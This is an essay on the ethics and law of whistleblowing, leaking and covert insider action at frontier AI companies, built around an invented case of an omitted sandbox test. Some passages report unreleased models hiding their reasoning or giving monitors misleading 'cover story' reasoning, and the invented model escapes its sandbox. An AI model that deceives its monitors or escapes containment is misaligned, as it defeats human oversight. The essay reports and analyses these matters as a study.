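# Whistleblowing, Leaking and Covert Insider Action at AI Companies: Ethics and Law

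## What insiders can do, and how the acts differ

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of their employees come to believe that their company is doing something dangerous or wrong. They can object inside the company, resign, go to a regulator or a journalist, or secretly work against their employer.

Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of serious wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, with the aim of stopping it. A leak is any unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, whatever its motive and whoever receives it. Some leaks are whistleblowing, and others are gossip, score-settling or attempts to make money. People in many industries have faced these choices for decades, but the choice is harder at AI companies in one respect, because only employees can see so much of the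 relevant evidence.

### What employees see

Most of what outsiders know about a developer's practices is what the developer chose to disclose, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observed. The report, which California's governor requested, cited a 2024 index on which 14 large developers averaged 31% for openness about their measures against risk.

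Employees work with models long before the public does, including some that are never released. They see the test results, the incidents and the arguments over both. Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than their released ones, and that staff have found these models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover story" reasoning for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to release such models at all and whether to keep training new ones. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so readers cannot check their accounts. Much of the article probably rests on leaks, which are one way outsiders learn of these matters.

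Regulators see only a little more than the public. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and to send the state quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a model has been used, including in the development of other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither specifies what developers must disclose about these internal deployments. It lists useful disclosures that outsiders often lack, including how long models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if a model can fool its monitors. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the regulator's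 position as circular, since "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel."

Outside evaluators narrow the gap between what insiders and the public know, but the developer sets the terms. These are independent organisations that a developer allows to test its models or review its safety work. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley. From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with staff, so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

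METR also read the private version of a safety report that Anthropic had published in August. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic's staff had added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. The public version had not left out a failed test, but the difference in emphasis still mattered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the catastrophic risk from the company's July models to be low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

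### How far ahead an employee is

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the insider's advantage. He compared having a job at a frontier developer, with the private information that comes with it, to learning immediately everything he would otherwise learn over the next *n* months. His median guess was that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if *n* were 2.5, which was close to the median view of the company employees he had asked.

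The figure is low because Shlegeris thinks companies hold few secrets that bear on safety. He sorts what they do hold into three areas:

- Safety work matters most. Employees know how their company trains models to behave, which problems keep coming up and how managers react to bad news. Little of this is public.
- Knowledge of what new models can do comes next. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten. By early 2026 competition had shortened such delays.
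- Algorithms matter least, in his view. Models that anyone can download are not far behind the closed ones, which suggests that the closed developers have no great store of hidden technique.

An employee's view is also incomplete, because it covers only one company and that company divides its secrets among teams. Shlegeris thinks a technical employee's knowledge is somewhat more than halfway from an outside researcher's to the chief executive's.

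The estimate is offered as one person's guess, and it measures the lead over an unusually well-informed outsider, since Shlegeris talks to company researchers all the time and hears the rumours. Legislators and newspaper readers are further behind. One reader who replied to the post pointed out that people inside a company work on a research direction for years before anyone knows that it will succeed, and thought that developers had kept many trade secrets. Another argued that running experiments teaches more than reading about them. The estimate is also hard to apply to whistleblowing, because 2.5 months is an average over many kinds of information, most of which comes out eventually, whereas a fact that a company has decided to leave out of its reports may never come out.

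Shlegeris expected the gap to shrink for a while and then widen, perhaps sharply, once a leading company's models were speeding up its own research and it had less need to release them. By autumn 2026 there were signs that the gap was widening. Mowshowitz argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at public models could still claim that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that adding Anthropic's internal models to the data made this claim untenable. Mowshowitz also noted that people at the companies had been saying loudly and in public that progress was speeding up. Outsiders had therefore heard the conclusion but lacked the means to check it, which an insider can supply.

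### One omitted test, seven ways to act

An invented case makes the possible acts easier to compare. A developer is about to release a new model and publishes a safety report listing the tests that the model passed. An engineer on the evaluation team knows that the report leaves out a test of whether the model would stay inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The model broke out several times during that test. The engineer does not know why the report omits it. Colleagues may have found the test faulty and dropped it, or a manager may have wanted to avoid a delay.

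**Internal dissent** means objecting through the company's own managers, committees, board or reporting channels. The engineer asks the report's editors about the missing test, then goes to the head of safety, then perhaps to the board. This is the quickest way to find any innocent explanation, but if there isn't one, the engineer may be complaining to the people who left the test out.

**Resignation in protest** withdraws the engineer's labour and usually makes the disagreement known. How much more the engineer can say depends on the agreements they have signed. A non-disclosure agreement bars them from revealing confidential information, which would include the sandbox test. A non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, even with public facts, so it could stop them from calling the company's safety reports unreliable. The public then learns that somebody left unhappy,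 but not why.

**A report to an authority** alerts officials to the omission, and they may be able to demand the test records and compare them with the company's filings. It also helps with the regulator's circular problem of needing information to know what to ask for. The law forbids employers to punish employees for some reports, which lawyers call protected disclosures. Such punishment, whether dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit, is called retaliation. The sections on law cover which reports qualify.

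**Disclosure to a journalist or outside safety group** reaches people who can publish but cannot compel anybody to answer. What the engineer hands over begins to matter here, because it may contain trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A competitor would gain little from one sentence saying that the model escaped its sandbox, but would pay for the full test file if it described how the company trained the model. Trade secrecy can hide evidence of danger along with legitimate business information, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats that as the most important reason to take whistleblowing seriously in AI.

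The boundary is less clear with outside evaluators, because the company itself has let them in. Employees with confidentiality agreements may still fear that speaking to outside reviewers would breach their contracts. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that managers solve this problem by explaining what staff may share. The fear has some basis, since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) connects the matter with an external evaluation organisation. The facts are disputed and are covered in a separate section below.

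**Covert informing** is a continuing activity. As a covert informant, the engineer stays in the job, says nothing to colleagues, and tells an outside group what is missing from this safety report and each later one. Colleagues keep telling the engineer things they would not share if they knew.

An engineer **entering as a planted insider** applies for the job in order to inform on the company or work against it, and is a corporate spy in the strict sense. This engineer might discover the missing test and message the outside group in exactly the same way, but the employer hired them without knowing their purpose.

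**Obstruction from within** means deliberately working badly, slowing projects or damaging them while appearing to cooperate. The engineer sets out to delay the model's release, whether or not they also tell anyone about the sandbox test. The engineer is making the company's decision for it, and nobody gets the chance to reply that the test was faulty.

### Five questions that separate the acts

The table sets out the usual answers.

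| Act | Who receives the information? | Open or hidden? | What does the actor reveal? | Deceit at hiring? | Inform or damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal dissent | Managers, committees, the board | Usually open | Nothing leaves the company | No | Inform |
| Resignation in protest | The employer, often the public | Open | The disagreement, sometimes its reason | No | Inform |
| Report to an authority | A regulator or other public body | Either | Evidence of danger | No | Inform |
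| Disclosure to a journalist or safety group | People who can publish or advise | Either | Evidence of danger, sometimes commercial secrets | No | Inform |
| Covert informing | Outsiders, repeatedly | Hidden | Whatever the job brings, including commercial secrets | No | Inform |
| Planted insider | Outsiders, often chosen before hiring | Hidden | Anything within reach | Yes | Either |
| Obstruction from within | Possibly nobody | Hidden | Possibly nothing | Not usually | Damage |

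Whistleblowers tend to move down the upper rows of the table, turning to more independent, external recipients over time. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) covers cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Over 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, only 13% reported anonymously, and whistleblowing often harmed their careers. Because the cases come from open sources, they probably leave out people who successfully stayed hidden, whom one would expect to find in the lower rows.

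The order does not rank the acts by how wrong they are. An engineer who openly gives a competitor the whole training method may do more harm than a planted insider who tells a regulator about one missing test. The questions also explain why definitions of whistleblowing disagree about borderline cases. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, defines a whistleblower as someone who comes across wrongdoing in the course of her work and reports it, inside or outside the organisation, to end a harmful policy. A planted insider does not fit this definition, because she took the job to find the wrongdoing. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* requires the recipient to be somebody the insider has no authority to contact, so an engineer who uses the company's own hotline does not count as a whistleblower under its definition. Obstruction meets neither definition, because it can be done without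 telling anybody anything.

There are four views on how far down the table the engineer may go. The most restrictive is that dissent should stay inside the company, and that an employee who cannot accept the outcome should resign and keep the company's secrets. Defenders of whistleblowing reply that employees may, and sometimes must, report serious wrongdoing to outsiders. A broader view is that the engineer may warn outsiders about a dangerous model even if no law required the company to publish the test. The most permissive view is that covert work against an employer, including obstruction, can be justified when the danger is grave enough and open methods will not avert it.

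## The view that dissent should stay inside the company or end in resignation

The most restrictive view holds that employees may argue inside the company or resign, but must keep its secrets either way. The case for this view starts from their promise of confidentiality.

### The promise and the people who rely on it

The engineer in the invented case knows about the missing sandbox test only because the company gave them access, which it did because they had freely signed a non-disclosure agreement. If they keep the salary and the access but break the agreement both depended on, they have kept their side of the bargain only while it suited them. Feeling strongly about the secret does not excuse this, because a promise of confidentiality is only needed for information someone might want to reveal.

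Colleagues rely on the promise too. Safety work goes badly unless people write down half-formed worries, report results that embarrass their own team and admit when they do not understand a model. They will do less of this if any reader might forward it to a newspaper. Leaks can also make a company share less with its own staff, so fewer people see the evidence a later objector would need. Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit that supports concerned employees. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he had heard, though he called it hearsay, that OpenAI kept its teams unusually separate and also leaked a lot. He suspected that each problem made the other worse. AIWI's later collection of cases lists a February 2026 press report that OpenAI's security team had used a custom version of ChatGPT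 to compare news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents, to work out who had had access to the leaked information. Such a search also covers the messages of employees who kept their promise.

Even on this view, the promise of confidentiality covers only particular information and does not oblige anyone to serve the company's interests for life. A former employee can call the company reckless without breaking that promise, as long as they reveal nothing confidential. The view also requires leaving to be a real option. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements were therefore awkward for anyone who defends it, because departing employees had to promise not to criticise the company or lose their vested equity.

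### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty in his sense is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and therefore more likely to complain. Managers take a complaint more seriously when they know the person making it could leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most about quality leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

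This supports the restrictive view up to a point, because it explains how a company could correct itself without anyone breaching a confidence. It also shows weaknesses in that view. If the most worried members of a safety team resign one by one, the least worried remain. Hirschman also noticed that exit works poorly against harms that reach everybody. A driver can escape a bad make of car by giving it up, but a researcher who resigns from an AI company still lives in the world that its models affect. He thought that people in that position would leave in order to denounce the organisation from outside, which a quiet resignation does not do.

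Staying also carries the risk that dissent becomes easy to ignore. Hirschman discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts, telling themselves that things would be worse without them. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters, whose objections everyone expected and could discount. A company's head of safety could easily end up in the same role.

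Hirschman described what loyalty does but left open whether employees owe it. The philosopher Ronald Duska argued in the 1980s, in *Whistleblowing and Employee Loyalty*, that they owe a company none. He reasoned that loyalty requires sacrifice without expecting repayment, and makes sense between people bound together for their mutual good, such as friends or family. A company brings people together to make a profit. It will dismiss a devoted employee when that is more profitable, and few people would call this a betrayal. Duska concluded that an employee who reports wrongdoing is not being disloyal.

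One reply to Duska is that the restrictive view never depended on loyalty to the company. Duska's argument removes the charge of disloyalty, but employees must still keep their promises, as even strangers must. An engineer can also owe colleagues candour and discretion while owing the firm nothing beyond the contract. A weaker reply is that AI companies are different. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) noted that many of them began as idealistic research labs, and people still join them for the mission. But this mostly helps Duska, because someone loyal to a mission of safe AI may have to oppose the company when it strays from that mission.

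### When a promise of secrecy lapses

Few defenders of confidentiality think every promise of secrecy is binding. The clearest exception is a promise to conceal serious harm, because two parties cannot agree to cancel what they owe to a third. If people who will use a model, or live near those who do, have a claim to know that it is dangerous, the company and the engineer cannot sign that claim away.

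The exception applies only when the harm is serious and silence helps it happen, and most confidential material at an AI company meets neither condition. Even when the exception applies, the rest of the promise still holds, so an engineer who may reveal that the model escaped its sandbox still has no right to reveal how the company trained it. The exception also does not settle who should be told. If a regulator could act on the warning, the engineer does not need to give it to a newspaper.

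Promises made in ignorance are harder to assess. The engineer signed before seeing any test results, and might say that they would never have signed had they known what the results would show. The company can answer that confidentiality agreements are meant to cover information employees have not yet seen, and that they would protect nothing if they stopped binding whenever an employee learned something unwelcome.

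Whether a promise of confidentiality still binds depends largely on what both sides could have foreseen. Anyone who takes a job at a frontier developer knows that it builds models with dangerous abilities and that some tests will go badly. The promise therefore covers a frightening result, but not a safety report that managers knowingly falsified, because the engineer had every reason to assume that the company would tell the truth about its tests. And if the company misled recruits about its safety practices to get their signatures, it can hardly hold them to what they signed. In the invented case, the promise still binds if colleagues dropped the sandbox test because it was faulty, but may well have lapsed if a manager hid it, so the engineer has a reason to ask inside the company first.

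### How the companies' own channels work

OpenAI (2026) sets out its reporting channels in a Raising Concerns Policy dated 12 January, which covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company. They can report anonymously through an Integrity Line, introduced in April 2024, which lets investigators ask them questions without learning who they are. The policy routes misconduct reports and AI safety concerns differently.

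| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policies | Good-faith worries that a model or product could cause harm, including gaps in testing |
| Where to take it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Ordinary working discussion first, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
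| What happens next | An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a rule | Compliance staff and subject experts check whether the right people are deciding on enough information |
| Who else may hear of it | The relevant manager, and the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious | Senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |
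| Timetable | Acknowledgement within two business days as a target, and normally an update within 30 days | No deadline; Compliance reports back when the review ends |

The engineer's wording could determine how the company handles the report. An allegation that somebody deliberately broke a safety policy by leaving out the test should start an investigation. A concern about a gap in the testing record should start a review, which OpenAI states is not a formal investigation. That review could properly conclude that the right executives knew about the test and chose to omit it. This would establish that the company followed its procedure, but would not answer the engineer's question of whether its public report misleads.

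The view that dissent should never leave the company is stricter than OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith, meaning with a reasonable belief that something needs attention. It also tells staff that they are always free to go to an outside authority, such as a regulator, Congress or California's attorney general, without warning the company first. However, it lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

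Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling catastrophic risk. Reports go by default to the officer in charge of those rules, but an employee who distrusts that officer can go to the board instead. AIWI pointed out that the document is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, since policies Anthropic had not published cover other kinds of misconduct. Anthropic also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

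Outsiders can read these documents partly because of *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign launched in summer 2025 by AIWI and a coalition of whistleblowing and AI safety groups. It asked developers to publish their whistleblowing policies and, as a second level of openness, data on how many reports they receive, what happens to them, and how many reporters complain of retaliation. At the launch, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies assessed that had published its policy. The campaigners argued that such policies contain no trade secrets and that most people report internally first. They cited figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, according to which three-quarters of the whistleblowers it had rewarded first raised their concerns inside their own companies.

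Some companies resisted. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that one, which Koch would not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. It also reported that executives were genuinely worried that staff would release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. The Information noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections on similar grounds. By January 2026, Anthropic had published its policy and OpenAI had expanded its own. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none, and no company had reached the second level. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Anthropic and OpenAI follow their published policies.

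### What employees know about these channels

Internal reporting channels are of little use to employees who don't know about them. AIWI surveyed staff at frontier developers in 2025, and Koch gave early results in his interview. 55% of respondents worked at companies that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know that it existed or where to find it. The vast majority had received no training on it, and some were unsure whether they were allowed to go to the board.

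Koch gave no sample size, and the survey was still running. AIWI had sent the links through its own network before opening the survey to the public, so respondents may mostly have been people already worried about the subject. The answers also predate both current policies. The survey makes it plausible that many employees did not know their options, but the 55% figure is weak evidence about AI company staff as a whole. AIWI has since designed another survey with Coventry University, with questions that only people working inside these companies should be able to answer.

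It is easier for a company to teach employees about its reporting procedures than to get them to trust those procedures. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes one employee who found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures, and another who expected that using them would bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than open punishment. Such fears are hard to allay with a policy, because a manager who passes someone over for interesting work rarely leaves proof of the reason.

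### What inside pressure and open exit have achieved

The broadest evidence that internal reporting does good comes from other industries. The campaign cites a 2020 study from George Washington University that covered nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Firms with more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The finding is a correlation, and well-run firms may simply attract more reports and fewer lawsuits. Still, it counts against the idea that a large number of reports is a sign of a bad company.

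The evidence from AI companies consists of individual cases, and two of the best known come from Google. Dragonfly was a censored search engine that Google was secretly building for China. Most Google employees learned of the project in August 2018 from the news site The Intercept, which had obtained leaked documents. About 1,400 of them signed a letter demanding more openness and ethical oversight. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, spent about a month seeking an explanation inside the company, then resigned and campaigned in public. In July 2019 a Google executive told the Senate that the company had ended the project. AIWI credits Poulson's campaign with contributing to that outcome. It probably did, along with the staff letter and pressure from politicians and human rights groups. The case is a problem for the restrictive view because most of the people who protested would not have known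 about the project without the earlier leak.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team at Google, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. According to AIWI, her manager had approved the paper before executives blocked it. Gebru set conditions for staying, backing what Hirschman calls voice with a threat of exit, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. She has always said that Google fired her. Her departure led to an open letter with 7,000 signatures, questions from members of Congress and a reorganisation of Google's ethics work. The paper came out the following spring. But she lost the position that had let her question Google's research before it was published.

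AIWI counts both among six cases of named whistleblowers. In all six, the person tried internal channels first, then went outside and saw some change at the company. This pattern proves little, because AIWI chose the cases and worked from public sources without asking the companies for their side. The list would leave out anyone who settled a concern quietly and kept their job, as well as anyone whom everybody ignored.

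By autumn 2026 employees had become bolder. More than 1,000 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition called "pacing the frontier". Curi reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also publicly supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Staff said they had helped push the company to take these positions. OpenAI said its positions followed from what it was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the companies pointed out that executives were also reacting to public hostility and a run of safety incidents.

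These researchers had unusual leverage because companies had been offering the most sought-after of them pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A contractor who labels training data or a junior engineer on an evaluation team cannot count on being listened to in the same way. OpenAI's dismissal of three employees that October suggested that its tolerance still had limits.

The best recent test of open exit is Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. He left after four months, giving up his equity, and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several colleagues who still worked there, including the researchers Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes the warning as a statement of what Coxon and his colleagues believed,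 with no confidential documents, so someone who holds the restrictive view could approve of all of it.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, Representative Ted Lieu pushed an existing bill that would require a "kill switch", and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, gave no sign that they saw the matter as urgent, and the House had four working days left before the elections. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. A month later, The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon would testify to the city council alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI,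 Google and Meta. Three of those companies had agreed to come after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them.

Coxon thus won attention quickly without revealing any secrets, partly because he gave up money and colleagues vouched for him. But he could not give sceptics anything to check, because the evidence stayed inside the company. Legislators who doubted him could only weigh one set of opinions against another.

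### When the leadership is the problem

Internal reports ultimately go to the people who run the company. If those people ordered the conduct in question, they learn of the complaint and perhaps who made it. In the discussion under *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI described how internal reporting usually goes wrong. Either the report reaches the managers involved, who intimidate the reporter, or the company moves the reporter to another team and leaves the culprit in place.

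OpenAI's policy is weak on this point. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the company had at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations. It also welcomed the decision to move responsibility to Compliance from the legal team, whose duty is to protect the company. But the new policy had no appeals process and did not make clear how independent Compliance was. Nor did it describe a separate route for complaints about senior leaders, as California's SB 53 requires. The company may have such a route in practice, but employees would not learn of it from the policy.

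Few developers have anyone else inside the company who could overrule the leadership. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. The scores measure what companies have written down, so some may do better in practice.

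Reaching the board doesn't guarantee much either. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Koch, joined OpenAI's programme of outside testers for GPT-4 in late 2022. He found the model's new safety measures trivially easy to break and could not get answers about them. After consulting friends in AI safety, he told his contacts at OpenAI that he would go to the board, and did. The board member he reached was confident they could get access to GPT-4 if they wanted it, which suggested to Labenz that the board knew little about the model. Soon afterwards OpenAI removed him from the programme, saying he had discussed it with outsiders. He had done so, and the company was applying its rules, but it lost a tester who estimated that he had done a fifth of the work. Labenz adds that without his friends' advice he might have gone to the press, which he now thinks would have been a mistake.

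Defenders of the restrictive view can answer that weak channels are a reason to build better ones. Other industries have established ways to do this, and some AI companies already use them. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every point of risk governance would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. This is a good argument to put to a board or a legislature, but it doesn't much help an engineer whose company hasn't yet made the improvements.

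Their better answer is that employees are poorly placed to judge whether the leadership is the problem. To their staff, managers who have weighed an objection and rejected it look much like managers who do not care, and an employee who is sure of the danger will easily believe that they do not care. If that belief released people from their promises, anyone who lost an important argument could consider themselves released, and colleagues would be right to stop speaking freely. OpenAI asks its staff to consider whether a decision they dislike was made in good faith, on sound reasoning and after real debate. If it was, the company has done what staff can fairly ask of it, and anyone who still cannot accept the decision can leave and say so, as Coxon did.

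This works for disagreements about how much risk to accept, which are probably most of the disputes inside AI companies, but not for concealment. Suppose the engineer's managers knew about the sandbox escapes and left them out of the safety report to avoid a delay. If the engineer resigns and keeps the secret, they can tell the public only that they have lost confidence in the company, and the report's readers will still believe that the model passed its tests.

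## The view that serious wrongdoing may, and sometimes must, be reported outside

Defenders of whistleblowing think the engineer may tell someone outside the company that the safety report misleads its readers, if the matter is serious enough. Most grant that the promise of confidentiality gives the engineer some reason to stay silent. They disagree about what outweighs that reason, and about when the engineer is obliged to speak rather than only permitted to.

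If employees are only permitted to report serious wrongdoing, they do nothing wrong by keeping quiet, but if they have a duty to report it, silence is itself wrong. The difference matters because speaking can be ruinous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* gives the example of Tyler Shultz, an employee of the blood-testing company Theranos, who reported the firm's deceptive practices to a state regulator. The company's lawyers then pursued Shultz and his family, who spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on their defense. Hardly anyone thinks Shultz was wrong to speak, but it is much harder to say that he would have wronged Theranos's patients by deciding that he couldn't afford to.

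### Bok on why whistleblowing needs a justification

Boot's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) notes that many people think whistleblowing needs justifying, which implies that it is wrong unless stronger reasons favour it. The philosopher Sissela Bok gave the classic account of what might make whistleblowing wrong in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (1980). She identified three elements of the act, dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation, each of which places its own demand on the whistleblower.

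Dissent means publicly contradicting the people in charge, and often most of one's colleagues. A dissenter should first make sure of the facts and ask whether the public will benefit from knowing them. Whistleblowers also breach loyalty, because they belong to the team. Bok compares this to stopping the game when one is neither the referee nor the coach. They should therefore look for other ways to fix the problem first. An accusation also targets particular people, who are owed fairness. The whistleblower should check that the charge is true, leave out irrelevant private matters, and sign their name where possible, so that the accused can respond.

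Duska's argument that nobody owes a company loyalty deals only with the second element. If the engineer tells a newspaper that the developer left out a test, everyone at the company will know which few people edited that report. Those people may have had a good reason for leaving the test out, and they will have to defend themselves in public against a colleague who never asked them about it.

Bok also thought that the danger should be present or close. A warning about faults in a railway that is about to carry passengers counts as whistleblowing in her sense, but a warning about a railway still being designed does not, because it is too early to say who will be hurt or who is to blame. The engineer's warning about a model that is about to be released passes this test, but a warning about models a company may build in five years would not, even if it were well founded.

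### De George's five conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George turned considerations like these into a checklist. He was writing about the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his wording. An engineer may go public about the safety of a product if three conditions hold:

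1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The engineer has told their superiors about the concern.
3. If the immediate superiors did nothing satisfactory, the engineer has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

The engineer has a duty to go public if two more conditions hold as well:

4. The engineer has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong.
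5. There is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

The first condition gives the reason for speaking, since the duty to prevent harm can outweigh what an employee owes the firm. The second and third make whistleblowing a last resort, which protects the company from needless damage and gives it the chance to explain. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* calls De George's framework the standard one in business ethics and gives his later wording of the second condition. Under that wording, an employee who does not meet the condition has not clearly acted justifiably, which is milder than saying they acted wrongly. De George offered conditions sufficient to justify going public, and left open whether a different set might also suffice.

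According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fourth and fifth conditions reflect a general rule that people need not make huge sacrifices to promote others' interests, even important ones. An employee who would lose their career and change nothing may therefore stay silent. De George applied this strictly. He thought the Ford engineers had to do their jobs well and tell management what they knew about safety, but had no duty to insist that management accept their standards, and so no duty to go to the press.

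Oddly, the list requires an employee to have documents for the duty to report outside, but not for the permission. Taken literally, it allows someone who is right about the danger to accuse colleagues in public without any evidence. Bok's demand for fairness is a good reason to require decent evidence in both cases, and to keep De George's higher standard, proof that would convince an impartial stranger, for the duty.

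### Davis's objection

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Michael Davis argued that this standard theory does not fit the whistleblowers we know about. He pointed to "a flood of exceptions", too many to treat as oddities, and sorted them into three paradoxes.

The paradox of burden concerns the sacrifice that whistleblowing requires. De George's duty to blow the whistle is like the duty to pull a stranger out of a pond, which binds us when helping requires little sacrifice, but whistleblowing usually requires more. If the duty lapses whenever the sacrifice is large, hardly any actual whistleblower had a duty to report, though many say they felt they had no choice.

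The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn about, so De George's fifth condition almost never holds. In *Why Would I Be a Whistleblower?*, Henschke similarly observes that whistleblowers make significant sacrifices and may bring about no significant change.

Davis illustrated the paradox of missing harm with the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the launch in January 1986, he and other engineers argued that the rubber seals in the boosters might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. Boisjoly then told a presidential commission what had happened. Most people regard his testimony as a model of whistleblowing, but it came too late to save the crew. It prevented a false record of the disaster,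 and if a false record counts as a "harm", the word means little more than "moral wrong".

Defenders of the standard theory answer that the paradoxes rest on misreadings of the theory and of cases such as Challenger. They have a point about Boisjoly, because other astronauts were going to fly on later shuttles, and an honest account of the seals made them safer. The paradoxes of burden and failure can also be answered. A moral standard can be correct even if few people meet it, and De George could say that most whistleblowers did more than they were obliged to do. This leaves one of Davis's complaints unanswered, that the theory has trouble explaining how whistleblowing could be permissible without being required. If breaking a confidence is justified only because it prevents serious harm, it is unclear what justifies it when the employee has no good reason to think that it will.

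### A duty that comes from one's own part in the wrong

Davis replaced the duty to prevent harm with the duty not to take part in wrongdoing. He observed that whistleblowers are usually deeply involved in the activity they reveal. In a passage quoted by Oxford University Press, he suggests that their obligation derives from "complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm."

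His complicity theory concerns what employees learn through their work for an organisation they joined voluntarily. They have a duty to reveal it if they believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong, and that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they reveal what they know. Both beliefs must be justified and true. An employee who had good reasons but was mistaken had no duty to speak, though others should probably excuse them for speaking.

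This theory handles the paradoxes well. We expect people to sacrifice far more to avoid doing wrong than to stop others from doing it. A driver who learns that his passengers are on their way to rob a bank must stop driving them, even if he loses his job and they find another car. Likewise, an employee has a duty not to contribute to a deception, even if it succeeds anyway. And because the theory is about wrongdoing, nobody has to show that the wrong would injure anyone.

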